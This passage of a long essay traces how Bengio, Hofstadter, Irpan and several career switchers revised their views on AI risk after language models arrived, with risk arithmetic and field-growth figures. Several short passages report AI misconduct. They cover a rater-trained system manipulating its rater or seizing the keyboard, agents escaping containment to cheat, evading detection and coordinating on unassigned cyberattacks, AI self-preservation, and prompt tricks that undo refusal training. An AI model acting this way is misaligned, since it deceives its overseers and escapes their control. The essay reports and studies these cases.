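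One plus one does leave some things out. An AI that nobody knows how to control is a catastrophe only if somebody builds it, it pursues something very harmful, and our defences fail. The FAQ breaks the problem into these steps, with four probabilities:

- P(A): within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company could afford.
- P(B): given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
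- P(C): given A, someone will give it instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- P(D): if A happens, followed by B or C, existing defences will protect us.

The approximate risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

where the square brackets contain the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Take a reader who thinks that P(A) is 5%, P(B) 30%, P(C) 50% and P(D) 80%. The brackets come to 65%, and the whole risk to 0.65%. As with any shortening of the timeline, raising P(A) raises the risk in proportion.

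The formula treats B and C as independent, which they probably aren't. Both are more likely if anyone can get hold of a superhuman AI, so they will often happen together, and the part in brackets then overstates the chance that at least one happens. This matters less than it might seem, because even if B could happen only when C did, the 65% would fall to 50%.

Bengio also claimed that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. If a million people have access and each has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. With a thousand people it is 0.1%, or about 630 times lower. The benefit shrinks if each person is much more likely to cause a disaster, but the calculation explains why he cared so much about who would be allowed to use such systems.

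Some of Bengio's colleagues objected that this was speculation. He told Lovely that it had to be, because there is no history of human extinctions to draw statistics from. In his August essay he borrowed an example from the physicist Leo Szilard. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was about a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative thing was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio argued that a scientist should not assert what the evidence does not support, but someone making a decision may have to act on the possibility anyway.

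### The BBC headline and his grandchild

On 31 May 2023, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio wrote in his August essay that he had never said so to the BBC or anyone else. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people in the field, especially those who had built their careers and identities around doing something useful for humanity. By his account, he was changing his mind about whether his research still fitted his values.

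The correction accurately reflects what he said, but the BBC was not far wrong about his mood. Also that August, he told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He said the situation looked "desperate for humanity".

He wrote most openly about his grandchild, who was then 20 months old. He could not rationally reject the possibility of catastrophe, or ignore what he felt for the child and for everyone else whose lives might be affected. Some days he wished he could brush the thoughts away. But the grandchild must have been born around the end of 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT's release, so love for the child can't by itself explain the timing. It more likely explains why Bengio found his revised forecast so hard to live with. He had known since 2019 what Russell's argument implied,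 but it took both a nearer date and a person to imagine in that future for it to trouble him much. Joe Carlsmith's fear also came late, but he had already been working on the problem for years.

Bengio now blames his earlier calm largely on motivated reasoning. In 2023 he told The New Yorker Radio Hour that it was more comfortable to think your work was good for humanity than to think it might be destructive. By October 2026 he was harsher, writing that he had believed what he needed to believe in order to keep doing work he loved. This explanation is probably partly right, and his whale argument seems careless for someone of his ability. But he was also calm because he thought scaling had limits, a view he defended in public and most experts shared. People who change sides tend to judge their old selves severely, and he admitted in 2023 that his new thinking was probably biased too.

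Bengio has come closer to expressing regret than Hinton. In the 2026 essay he wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened to the people who warned them much earlier. Krueger, whom he thanks in the August 2023 essay, was one of those people.

### From the pause letter to LawZero

Bengio was already interested in the social effects of AI. He had worked on the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, in 2017 and 2018, and had then led an international working group on the subject. He saw his concern about losing control of AI as a natural continuation of this work, and thought there was no need to choose between addressing present harms and future ones.

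After signing the pause letter, Bengio testified to the Senate, and in November 2023 he took charge of what became the International AI Safety Report. He wanted it to summarise the existing science on advanced AI for governments without doing new research, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Briefly's *It keeps me awake at night* reports that the advisory panel he chairs has representatives from 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations.

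Bengio had told TIME that he also meant to move his own research towards technical safety, and he did. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. He had turned down industry salaries all his life to pursue the principles of intelligence, so this was a large change of work. It is much better documented than most such changes in this period.

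LawZero's main project, which Bengio calls Scientist AI, is meant to avoid problems he sees in current training. Language models first learn to imitate people, who have goals. Developers then train them by trial and error to earn good ratings. A system trained this way might satisfy the person giving the rating, but it could also manipulate that person or, in Bengio's example, seize control of the keyboard used to enter it. So he wants to build a system that has no goals of its own and does not try to please anyone. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and answer honestly. People could use it for research or to check actions proposed by a more autonomous AI.

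In January 2026 he said that this work had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". He was very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals, and increasingly confident that they could do it in a reasonable number of years. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that three years earlier he had felt "desperate", a word he also used to TIME in 2023, because he had no idea how anyone could solve the problem.

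Bengio said he had become more hopeful because of a line of thinking that convinced him there was a way forward, not because of any single breakthrough. He had heard good arguments for the danger for years but was not much moved until he saw working systems. Yet arguments were enough to give him hope about a system that nobody had yet built at full scale, and he had founded the organisation that aimed to build it. This doesn't make him wrong, but outsiders have less reason to share his confidence than they had to share his surprise at GPT-4, which they could try for themselves.

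In 2023 Bengio himself pointed out another difficulty, which is that people can turn an AI without goals into an agent. That spring a program called Auto-GPT had done this to ChatGPT, which only answered messages, by making it pursue goals and set its own subgoals. Someone could do the same to a Scientist AI by asking which action was most likely to bring about some result, carrying it out, and asking again. The combined system would have goals even if the honest predictor had none. Bengio accepts that a safe method could become "a tool of domination" in the wrong hands. LawZero relies partly on its board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and is meant to help decide whom to work with and what to share. That may protect LawZero's own system, but not one that somebody else builds from its published ideas.

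### More hope for a solution, less for the companies

Bengio sounded more alarmed again in the second half of 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published in September, described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, such as cyberattacks. A few days later he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of the technology and needed guardrails like those on nuclear weapons (*‘We’re losing control,’ says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026). He had also made the comparison with arms control in 2023, but about systems that might exist in a few years.

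On the same day, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to its work. In October, Bengio wrote that he had "never been more confident" that there was a path to AI that stays under human control. But he also wrote that he didn't expect governments to regulate in time, and that safety work inside the leading companies was not slowing the race enough.

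He addressed that October essay to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work, and asked them to leave the frontier companies if safety was their priority. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, such as better information and far greater resources. Carlsmith and Deep Ganguli had both given similar reasons for working at Anthropic, or at least for thinking that good could come of it. Much depends on whether a company would slow down if its safety researchers left or carry on with fewer of them. Bengio does not settle this in the essay, and he had an interest in the answer because he was also recruiting for LawZero, which he wrote lacked time and "people like you".

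At the end of November, Bengio was still warning that society was not ready for what was coming, in CBS News' *“We’re racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

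## Douglas Hofstadter: alarm without a change of work

Douglas Hofstadter is a professor of cognitive science and comparative literature at Indiana University, and much of his research is about how people think by analogy. His 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, about how a self can arise from lifeless parts, won a Pulitzer Prize and led many of its readers into AI. He did not help invent modern neural networks, and for years he was one of their best-known critics.

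Hofstadter learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a whole program. He saw AI as the art of making very rigid machines behave fluidly. He thought this was possible in principle, because a brain is a physical object too, but he expected anything even remotely like a human mind to take hundreds of years. Even then, he imagined machines approaching the human level and never passing it.

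In public, Hofstadter remained a sceptic until shortly before ChatGPT. In an interview at 72, Quartz's *Q&A*, he explained why AI was far from intelligent. In 2018 he criticised Google Translate as shallow, and *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018) replied that he was right about much of this but badly wrong in places. He later wrote in an essay for the Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, that the achievements of neural networks were astonishing, but that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its answers, only a huge amount of absorbed text. A forum post, *douglas hoftstadter concerned about ai xrisk*, later described trying some of his trick questions on GPT-4, which got them right.

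### The interview of June 2023

Hofstadter sounded very different in Amy Jo Kim's interview *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast episode released at the end of June 2023. He said that the collapse of his core beliefs was traumatic and that humanity might soon be "eclipsed". Part of him thought this would take five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He said AI might destroy us or become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He thought about it practically every day, had not been so depressed for a very long time, and answered "Not much" when Kim asked what brought him joy.

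He also gave a reason for taking the models seriously that went back to a program he had written in the 1960s. The program strung random words together according to rules of grammar, and some of the results were funny or nearly sensible. Hofstadter asked himself why his own sentences meant something and the program's did not. He decided that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently and over a long time, and that his program's words had no meaning because they tracked nothing.

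By this standard ChatGPT did much better. It still produced nonsense, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3n + 1 is odd (if n is 1, the number is 4). But most of what it wrote was coherent and sensible, so Hofstadter felt he had to grant its words some meaning. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it we were.

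The last step is the most doubtful, since many people who accept that machines can think do not believe that machines feel anything. But the argument that people could lose control of AI doesn't depend on that step.

Hofstadter mainly feared that AI would supersede humans, and the speed of the change was a large part of that fear. He told Kim that handing over to our successors might be all right if it took hundreds of years, but that it was happening in a few. He compared AI to fire and thought we might already have set the forest alight. He also recalled Hinton saying that part of him regretted his own life's work.

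### A network that runs in one direction

Hofstadter was astonished that such simple networks could do so much. In a language model, signals pass through each layer once, from first to last. He would never have expected deep thinking from neurons that fire in only one direction, and he told Kim that this just showed he was naive.

Hofstadter had long believed that loops were essential to having a mind. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a way of encoding statements about proofs as statements about numbers, which let him write a statement about numbers that, when decoded, amounts to "I am not provable". Hofstadter thought a brain does something similar when it builds a model of itself, and he called this kind of self-reference a strange loop. In an essay written after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, he said he did not expect full human intelligence from anything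 with an architecture far simpler than a brain's.

A technical reply to his puzzle is that the signals run one way while the model produces a single token, but the model then adds that token to its input and runs again. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so over a 100-token answer the computation can form a chain of up to 96 × 100 = 9,600 layers. The model can write down an intermediate result and use it later, as a person does with pencil and paper. Models do this when they work through a problem step by step, the ability that changed Roger Grosse's timeline.

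This loop carries little information, though. GPT-3's last layer produces 12,288 numbers, but only one token, chosen from about 50,000, goes back to the first layer, which is less than 16 bits. The model can also use intermediate results from earlier tokens, but it cannot send them back to an earlier layer. Hofstadter was therefore right that these networks lack the brain's dense two-way signalling, though he was mistaken in thinking that fluent conversation required it.

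Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, calls the loop "dynamical feedback" rather than self-reference. He points out that nobody had to build in the models' ability to talk about themselves. It came with the ability to talk about everything else, just as computers need no special part to run programs on their own code. A defender of Hofstadter could say that a strange loop emerges during training, and Aaronson admits that nothing in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* rules this out. But he doubts that anyone who had not grown up on the book would find it a useful way to think about language models. He leaves open whether self-reference has something to do with consciousness.

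### Chess, Chopin and a meeting at Google

Hofstadter's fears predated the interview, though people who knew him only from his essays could easily take it for a sudden reversal. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher and his former doctoral student, had already described them in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. In May 2014 she went with him to a meeting at Google, where he spoke to about 20 engineers. Several said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had spurred their careers. He told them that he was "terrified" and that he was horrified to see people rushing ahead blindly to create AI.

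Mitchell's quotations come from an interview with Hofstadter after the meeting, and she says they match the content and tone of his talk. Her book came out three years before ChatGPT, so hindsight could not have influenced it. At Google, he worried that we would be caught off guard and "left in the dust", and he used both expressions again with Kim nine years later.

His doubts had begun with chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had predicted that no program would beat every human player unless it had general intelligence. A friend who was a chess champion and a psychologist had persuaded him that masters rely on recognising patterns, which brute calculation could not replace. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by calculating very fast. Hofstadter told the Google engineers that he had been "dead wrong".

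Music upset him more. A program called EMI composed a mazurka in the style of Chopin, and when he played it on his piano, it sounded enough like Chopin to trouble him deeply. He later had a pianist play one mazurka by EMI and one by Chopin at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, and many of the faculty mistook EMI's for Chopin's.

In the 2023 interview, Hofstadter listed chess, Go and translation among the shocks that came before ChatGPT, but they had not all affected him in the same way. After a program beat one of the world's best Go players, he still told Quartz that AI was far from intelligent, and he later attacked Google Translate.

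After Deep Blue, Hofstadter concluded that chess was more mechanical than people had realised and that human intelligence was as profound as ever. This was reasonable, since Deep Blue could play chess but couldn't hold a conversation or do anything else. Language is much harder to dismiss as mechanical, because people use it to talk about nearly everything they think about. ChatGPT also produced the coherent, connected sentences that he had treated as a sign of meaning since the 1960s. This may explain why the models of 2022 and 2023 overturned a belief that had survived earlier advances in AI.

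Mitchell thought Hofstadter was terrified in 2014 that intelligence and creativity would turn out to be too easy to produce. He told her that if a small chip could match Chopin, it would destroy his sense of what humanity was about. Someone could feel that grief about human nature even if the machine were perfectly safe. But Hofstadter also said at Google that people might be superseded and become relics, so his fears already went beyond that grief. By 2023 he was also saying that AI might destroy humanity, and he expected the change much sooner than he had before.

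The title of one of his essays roughly records how his sense of the timing changed. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, he told Horgan (2025) that in about 1993 he had written "Who will be we, in 2493?", which asked whether intelligent machines descended from us would count as "us". A few years later he changed the year to 2093, and in 2025 he wondered whether to change it again, to 2033, when he will be 88. A title is not a forecast, and he was dating these changes from memory. But if the title is any guide, the belief he told Kim was collapsing had been weakening for about 25 years, and the language models brought the date within his own lifetime.

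### Why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, according to GPT-4

Days after the interview became widely known, the Atlantic published an essay in which Hofstadter attacked GPT-4. An admirer had asked the model to explain, in Hofstadter's voice, why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. GPT-4 produced a smooth account in which he studied the three men's works, noticed a common thread and built the book on it.

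The book actually grew out of a 32-page letter to a friend about Gödel, minds and computers. Hofstadter brought in Bach after typing the word "fugue" above a dialogue on a whim, and Escher after his father suggested adding some pictures. GPT-4's version was plausible, but he called it "a travesty from top to bottom", as quoted in The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023).

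Hofstadter was baffled that many insightful people, including friends, wanted to hand intellectual work to opaque systems. He warned that if enough people came to treat such systems as reliable authorities on the world, it would undermine the nature of truth on which society rests. According to *Hofstadter on LLMs* (2023), he also called the models "repellent and threatening to humanity", partly because they were flooding the world with fakery.

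Distrusting what a technology produces now is consistent with fearing where it is going. Suppose a model answers 30% of factual questions wrongly, and its error rate halves every year. After two years it is still wrong 7.5% of the time, which is too often for an encyclopedia. After five years it is wrong less than 1% of the time. A reader in the second year would be right both to check its answers and to worry about what it would soon be able to do. The model's fluency is impressive, but it also makes mistakes dangerous, because people are more likely to believe a false biography if it is well written.

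Hofstadter expressed both attitudes in a second essay that July, *Learn a Foreign Language Before It's Too Late*, in The Atlantic. He called a runaway intelligence explosion the scariest aspect of AI, then described machine translation as "slick but soulless". When an Italian friend died, he spent hours writing to the family in Italian, two or three times as long as it would have taken in English. A program could have translated an English letter in a moment, but he felt that the words would not have been his, an objection that would hold even if the translation were perfect.

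His views on what happens inside the models are harder to reconcile. He had told Kim that people who call everything ChatGPT produces meaningless are misled, and that something in GPT-4 seemed to merit the word "I". But in The Atlantic he wrote of machines with "no inner life of their own". The difference between present output and future progress doesn't explain this, because both remarks are about the systems of 2023. He seems to have been sure of his fear but torn about whether these systems had minds.

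### Still frightened in 2025

In 2023 Hofstadter told the New York Times that ChatGPT scared the daylights out of him. When Horgan asked in June 2025 whether it still did, Hofstadter said yes, and that all of today's AI did. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and pushes harder on the accelerator because it is fun. He thought an intelligence explosion was very possible, though he could not say when.

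The following month the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, published Hofstadter's reply to a reader who believed that chatbots had become conscious. (Mind Matters' *Computer scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* gives the date as 9 July 2025.) Hofstadter had received dozens of such emails, full of excited talk about recursion and of equations such as "Alignment x Love = Awakening". He found nothing in them that resembled genuine thinking. He pointed out that the models had absorbed thousands of science-fiction stories about conscious robots, and he warned the reader about the Eliza effect. The effect, named after a simple chatbot of the 1960s, is the tendency to see a mind behind a program's words.

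Hofstadter's old test for meaning could allow both the letter and what he told Kim, though the letter looks like a retreat. People can check a model's answers about chemistry against chemistry, and over many answers they can see that its words track something. When a model describes its own awakening, its words may only track the stories it has read. Hofstadter did not draw this distinction in the letter, and he may simply have become more sceptical about machine thought while staying just as afraid of where it was heading.

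His fear did not lead him to AI safety work. He told Horgan that he increasingly saw himself as an artist and that cognitive science was only a small part of what he did. He was playing the piano every day, learning salsa and preparing a second book of his visual art. The first, *Ambigrammia*, was about ambigrams, which are words drawn so that people can also read them in another way, such as upside down or backwards. He had spent most of his time on such things for about thirty years, so the language models did not push him into them. He was 78 when he spoke to Kim, and he told her he saw no way of going back.

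Hofstadter came closest to working on the problem long before GPT-3, when he organised symposia on the prospect of superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000.

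## Alex Irpan and other engineers who changed jobs

In July 2024 Alex Irpan began winding down eight years of robotics work at Google and joined Google DeepMind's AI safety team. He was not very frightened of AI, unlike Douglas Hofstadter, who was terrified but kept doing the same work. In a blog post that August, Irpan sorted his reasons for the move into "boring", "spicier" and "full spice", and only the last group was about danger.

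### Irpan's forecasts before he moved

Irpan had published forecasts well before he changed jobs, so readers can check how far language models had shifted his views. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, published in August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper, Irpan (2020) estimated when AI would match or exceed people at 95% or more of economically valuable work, and gave his estimates from 2015 as well. Irpan (2024) updated his forecasts in January 2024, about six months before he changed jobs.

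| Chance that such AI exists | Date given in 2015 | Date given in 2020 | Date given in January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2045 | 2035 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2045 | 2045 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2070 | 2070 |

GPT-3 did better than Irpan expected, but he wrote that he had first shortened his timeline before people began playing with the model, and that GPT-3 prompted him to explain why. One reason was that by 2020 networks were learning a surprising amount from unlabelled images and text. He had previously expected progress to stall because bigger networks would need far more hand-labelled examples.

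Irpan also took a few years off his estimate after reading an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He had skipped it for years because a friend's summary made it sound familiar, and finally read it out of boredom. The essay argues that researchers misjudge the future by imagining that they will have to build it with today's tools, and Irpan decided he had made that mistake.

In 2020 Irpan wrote that GPT-3 had no notion of intent or agency, and that adding one would probably be much harder than it sounded. He was surprised when training on examples of instructions and good answers was enough to make a model act as if it followed the user's intent, which he thought was close enough to really following it. He had also described a route to early human-level AI in which a useful app paid for ever larger models. He thought this unlikely in 2020, but then saw it happen. By 2024 he attributed about 80% of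 progress to computing power, up from 65% in 2020 and 50% in 2015.

Even so, his median stayed at 2045. He thought such AI would come fairly soon if scaling kept working, but would take a long time if it stopped. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made him take the early possibility more seriously, so he moved his 10% date seven years earlier and left the other two unchanged. After seeing the same models, Yoshua Bengio put a 90% probability on a date 5 to 20 years away.

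### Why he left robotics

By 2024 Irpan had been on the robotics team longer than any of his last three managers, and he wanted a change. He had first thought about leaving about three years earlier. Then his team won the MIT Mystery Hunt, a puzzle contest whose winners have to write the next one. Writing it took up all of 2022, and he spent much of 2023 recovering. This was part of the reason he didn't move to safety until 2024, so the date alone doesn't show that GPT-4, released the year before, prompted the move.

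His interests had also been drifting away from robotics. He had always cared more about how an agent learns to choose good actions than about the machinery it controls. He preferred reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and can in principle become better than people. Roboticists were turning instead to imitation learning, in which a robot copies demonstrations, because it was easier to debug and gave results sooner. He had put up with the hardware because it kept researchers honest, since a robot either works in the real world or doesn't.

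Then language models began to act as software agents. Irpan reasoned that if general-purpose robots ever arrived, general software agents would already be working by then. If he stayed in robotics, he expected to spend more time on the boundary between software and hardware and less on how an agent reasons. The models influenced his move most clearly by giving him a better way to study agent reasoning, which he already wanted to do. He also thought that if he was going to switch, he should do it early, because expertise takes time to rebuild.

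Irpan joined a safety team rather than one that builds agents partly because safety research had changed. In the early 2010s, the work he saw was about idealised agents and the limits of computation. He enjoyed the mathematics but doubted it would matter. By 2024 much of the field ran experiments on real models, which suited his skills. Scott Aaronson had also waited for a problem he could work on, though he wanted a theoretical one.

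Irpan also considered research on fairness, such as bias in programs that decide on bank loans. He thought it was important, but it didn't involve enough agents to interest him.

### An estimate of about 2%

Irpan's case for working on safety starts from ordinary engineering problems. A system often optimises something slightly different from what its developers intended, and it often fails on cases nobody thought to test. People currently catch such faults by watching closely, but Irpan doubted that this would be enough for systems that produce millions of outputs a second, or whose work is too good for a person to judge. He also accepted the usual argument that a strong enough system might try to keep itself running.

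At one point he sat down with a list of questions and worked out a number. The method looks like this:

P(disaster) = P(AI that transforms society by some date) × P(it pursues goals, given that) × P(it seeks power, given that) × P(it succeeds, given that)

His list continued, and he didn't publish his answers, but his final estimate was around 2%. Answers of 50%, 50%, 40% and 20%, multiplied together, would give the same figure. Changing the last one from 20% to 60% would triple it, so the difference between 2% and 5% doesn't mean much.

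Irpan described himself as "the kind of person who thinks 2% risks of doom are worth looking at". One reason to think so is the number of lives at stake. Suppose the whole field could halve a 2% risk, and one more researcher adds a thousandth of its effort. That researcher would lower the chance of disaster by one in 100,000, which would save 80,000 lives on average in a population of eight billion. Irpan made no such calculation, and wrote that he wasn't "crunching the numbers" of his expected utility. He found the problem interesting and thought a 2% risk was high enough to make it important.

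The weak part of the calculation is the assumption that safety work makes things safer. Irpan knew this objection and gave several examples. People worried about safety discovered the scaling laws that companies now use to build stronger models. Training on human feedback led to ChatGPT. More recently, hobbyists had taken up a technique for studying the inside of a network because it made a model's safeguards easier to get around. He answered that aiming for safety while confused is better than not aiming for it at all, but that is true only if such work does no harm, which is the point in dispute.

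Irpan changed one of his beliefs about the danger of AI because of how the market developed after ChatGPT, not because of how clever the model was. He used to think that the best thing for alignment would be to get AI products to customers while mistakes still did little harm, because developers would learn from them. ChatGPT tested that idea, and he wished that more safety research had come of it. Companies fixed the faults that stopped people from buying and could make money while ignoring the harder ones.

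Irpan expressed far less fear than Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio did in 2023. He had supported effective altruism from about 2015 to 2018 and already knew the arguments. He thought current methods had a low chance of leading all the way to superhuman AI, though a higher one than he was comfortable with. He also said the move might not be permanent, and that he would reconsider if AI progress stalled. His posts from 2020 and January 2024 are just as calm as the one about his new job, in which he had some reason to sound relaxed because he was writing publicly as a Google employee. Hinton's estimate of the risk is five to ten times higher than Irpan's, but he did not take up safety research.

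Irpan went on to do safety research. In an Alignment Forum post, he, Alex Turner and three colleagues described how simple changes to a prompt can undo a model's training to be accurate or to refuse harmful requests.

### Less well-known accounts

Irpan could change teams without leaving his employer. Most people who wanted to move after 2022 had to find someone to hire them.

Ziyue Wang started learning about AI safety in May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out. About four months later, Wang's *My thoughts on AI and personal future plan* explained the decision to become a safety research engineer. Wang used GPT models to illustrate the problem, because most of their training goes into predicting text and very little into being helpful. Wang compared this to educating children for years without telling them what a good intention is, and saw the many tricks that make a polite chatbot rude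 as a sign that the later training in helpfulness doesn't go deep. The analogy is loose, because a network that predicts text may not form intentions as a child does, and Wang acknowledged this difference.

Wang came to see the matter as urgent because of an estimate in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* that the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century is about 10%. Wang had also read Paul Christiano on what alignment means. At the time of writing, Wang didn't have a safety job or a strong preference about which problem to work on.

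A former software developer in Canada tells a less hopeful story in *An AI safety career switch postmortem*. GPT-2 had "properly spooked" the developer in 2019, a year before GPT-3. The developer, a philosophy graduate who had dropped mathematics at school, responded by studying statistics and calculus in the evenings and on weekends while working as a programmer, and made friends at Mila, Bengio's institute. The developer changed careers only in early 2023, citing burnout from coding and feeling helpless about AI, and the postmortem doesn't mention ChatGPT.

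The developer planned to help AI researchers and policymakers understand each other. To prepare, the developer took a master's degree in international affairs, read a great deal about AI policy, sent summaries of safety research to a senior civil servant and completed a government internship. After graduating, the developer applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and for posts at organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report. None led to an interview. By 2026, seven years after GPT-2 and three after leaving programming, the developer had given up.

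Jim Chapman had degrees in mechanical and civil engineering and had spent most of his career in urban planning. In *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, Chapman (2025) says he became worried about AI through conversations with his son. ChatGPT came up during a game of table tennis, and he was puzzled to hear that a computer program couldn't do maths. His son also thought that AI might make retirement planning pointless, because it would lead either to abundance or to disaster. Chapman was 57 in 2023 and could have retired within a year.

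He spent about 740 hours on the change between late 2023 and the end of 2024. By his figures, that included roughly 125 hours of podcasts, 15 hours of research papers and more than 130 short conversations with people in or near the field. He applied for 21 jobs, one of which had attracted 372 applicants, and got none of them. He didn't realise until April 2024 that he could offer his experience of running organisations and need not start from nothing. In June 2025 he became operations director of MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, according to Chapman in *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*. His search doesn't seem unusual. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' professional experience who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had made.

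Others do not mention a language model when they explain why they moved. A researcher from Chad, who signs as S.D., was working on AI for farming in Niger when someone S.D. knew described the existential risk from AI. S.D. dismissed it at first. In April 2022, S.D.'s father was permanently disabled in a motorbike accident on a broken bridge. In *why I decided to work on AI safety*, S.D. recalls thinking that AI might do harm in the same way, through neglect and poor planning rather than malice. S.D. quit in 2023 and has since done research on deceptive behaviour in AI. Marais (2026), then a web developer, writes in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* that her turning point was a video about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control. She thinks the recommendation algorithm showed her the video because she was already worried about what AI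 was doing to her trade.

People who write about their careers on blogs and forums are not a random sample, and someone who panicked after reading about GPT-4 and took a safety job may never have written about it. But in these accounts, the models mostly prompted conversations or gave people a concrete example of arguments they then met in books, courses and videos. The clearest case of shock was a reaction to GPT-2, and it led to a career change only four years later.

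### People, papers and applications

About 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, according to rough counts of staff at organisations that focus on it. The number of technical researchers rose from 300 to 600, and the number of people in policy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. These counts leave out many academics and include some people at institutes with a broader focus who mostly study other things.

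Of the 69 technical groups in the 2025 count, 39 had started by the end of 2022, including 23 in 2021 and 2022. GPT-3 might explain some of the growth in those two years, but ChatGPT came out too late to explain it. Philanthropists were also spending heavily at the time, and people who had already worked on safety at OpenAI founded Anthropic, one of the largest groups on the list.

Two other data series cover the years after ChatGPT. One is the share of papers at three leading machine learning conferences that were about AI safety, which a language model judged from their titles and abstracts. The other is the number of people who applied to MATS each summer.

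| Year | Safety papers among all accepted papers | Applications to MATS, summer round |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | – |
| 2022 | 48 of 4,998 (1.0%) | – |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 461 |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 1,184 |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,454 |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) | 2,210 |

The share of papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, about when research begun after ChatGPT would have reached the conferences. Some of that growth can be explained without researchers changing their views, because many of the papers are about getting language models to follow instructions or breaking their safeguards, which nobody could study until such models existed. Most of the new papers come from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder, compared with about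 150 of 954 in 2026. This fits David Krueger's memory of colleagues who took up alignment as a practical problem and did not fear extinction.

The figure of 461 applicants comes from the Longterm Wiki, and the later ones come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. Together they imply growth of about 69% a year, close to the 70% that Kidd (2025) reported as director of MATS in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*. Kidd also wrote that, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, its application rate was growing 4.7-fold each year. The winter rounds at MATS drew only 878 and 1,296 people, so growth there was less smooth than the summer figures suggest.

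A rise in applications to MATS does not necessarily mean that the models had alarmed more people. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* records that MATS advertised its summer 2023 programme on Twitter and was mentioned on a popular YouTube channel, although the organisers had not yet seen many applicants from these sources. The programme was also becoming a better career move. When MATS surveyed 123 former participants in 2025, 30 credited it with strengthening their résumés and 24 with giving them professional connections. Places grew more slowly than demand. In *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, Rocket, Gil and colleagues counted 60 participants in 2023, about 13% of applicants. In 2026 MATS made about 120 offers, to roughly 5% of applicants.

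### What entrants say influenced them

New models, new money, new jobs and heavy press coverage all arrived within a few years of one another, so these growth figures don't show how much each contributed. Another approach is to ask people what influenced them. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) describes the largest relevant survey, from 2023. Asya Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any answers.

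Of 329 respondents, 82 named a university group and 66 named 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity. Yudkowsky's writing got 37 mentions and Nick Bostrom's got 12. No language model appears in the table of common answers.

That is weaker evidence against the models' influence than it looks. Bergal mentions that people also gave answers such as "my partner" and "inherent curiosity", but her table lists only programmes, organisations and writers, so it might have left out GPT-3 even if several people had named it. The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, too early for ChatGPT to show up much. Bergal also warns that the answers may be skewed because her team found some respondents through organisations that recruit people into the field, and funded many of those organisations. In 2025 the team gave away more than $150 million for such recruitment and training, so it had an interest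 in the result, though it also knew the field unusually well.

The question also makes it hard to compare the influence of a model with that of a university group. A person can become worried because of GPT-3 and then find a job through a student society, and only the society would naturally count as an influence on their career. One of the stories Bergal collected is about Adam Kaufman, who now works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrusted AI. He had long thought that superintelligence would be frightening but didn't expect it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group at Harvard, and as language models kept improving he became increasingly convinced that the problem was urgent. When Bergal asked what had mattered most, he talked about the group and said that without it he would probably just have been "more depressed and confused" about what to do.

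## What other AI researchers concluded from the same models

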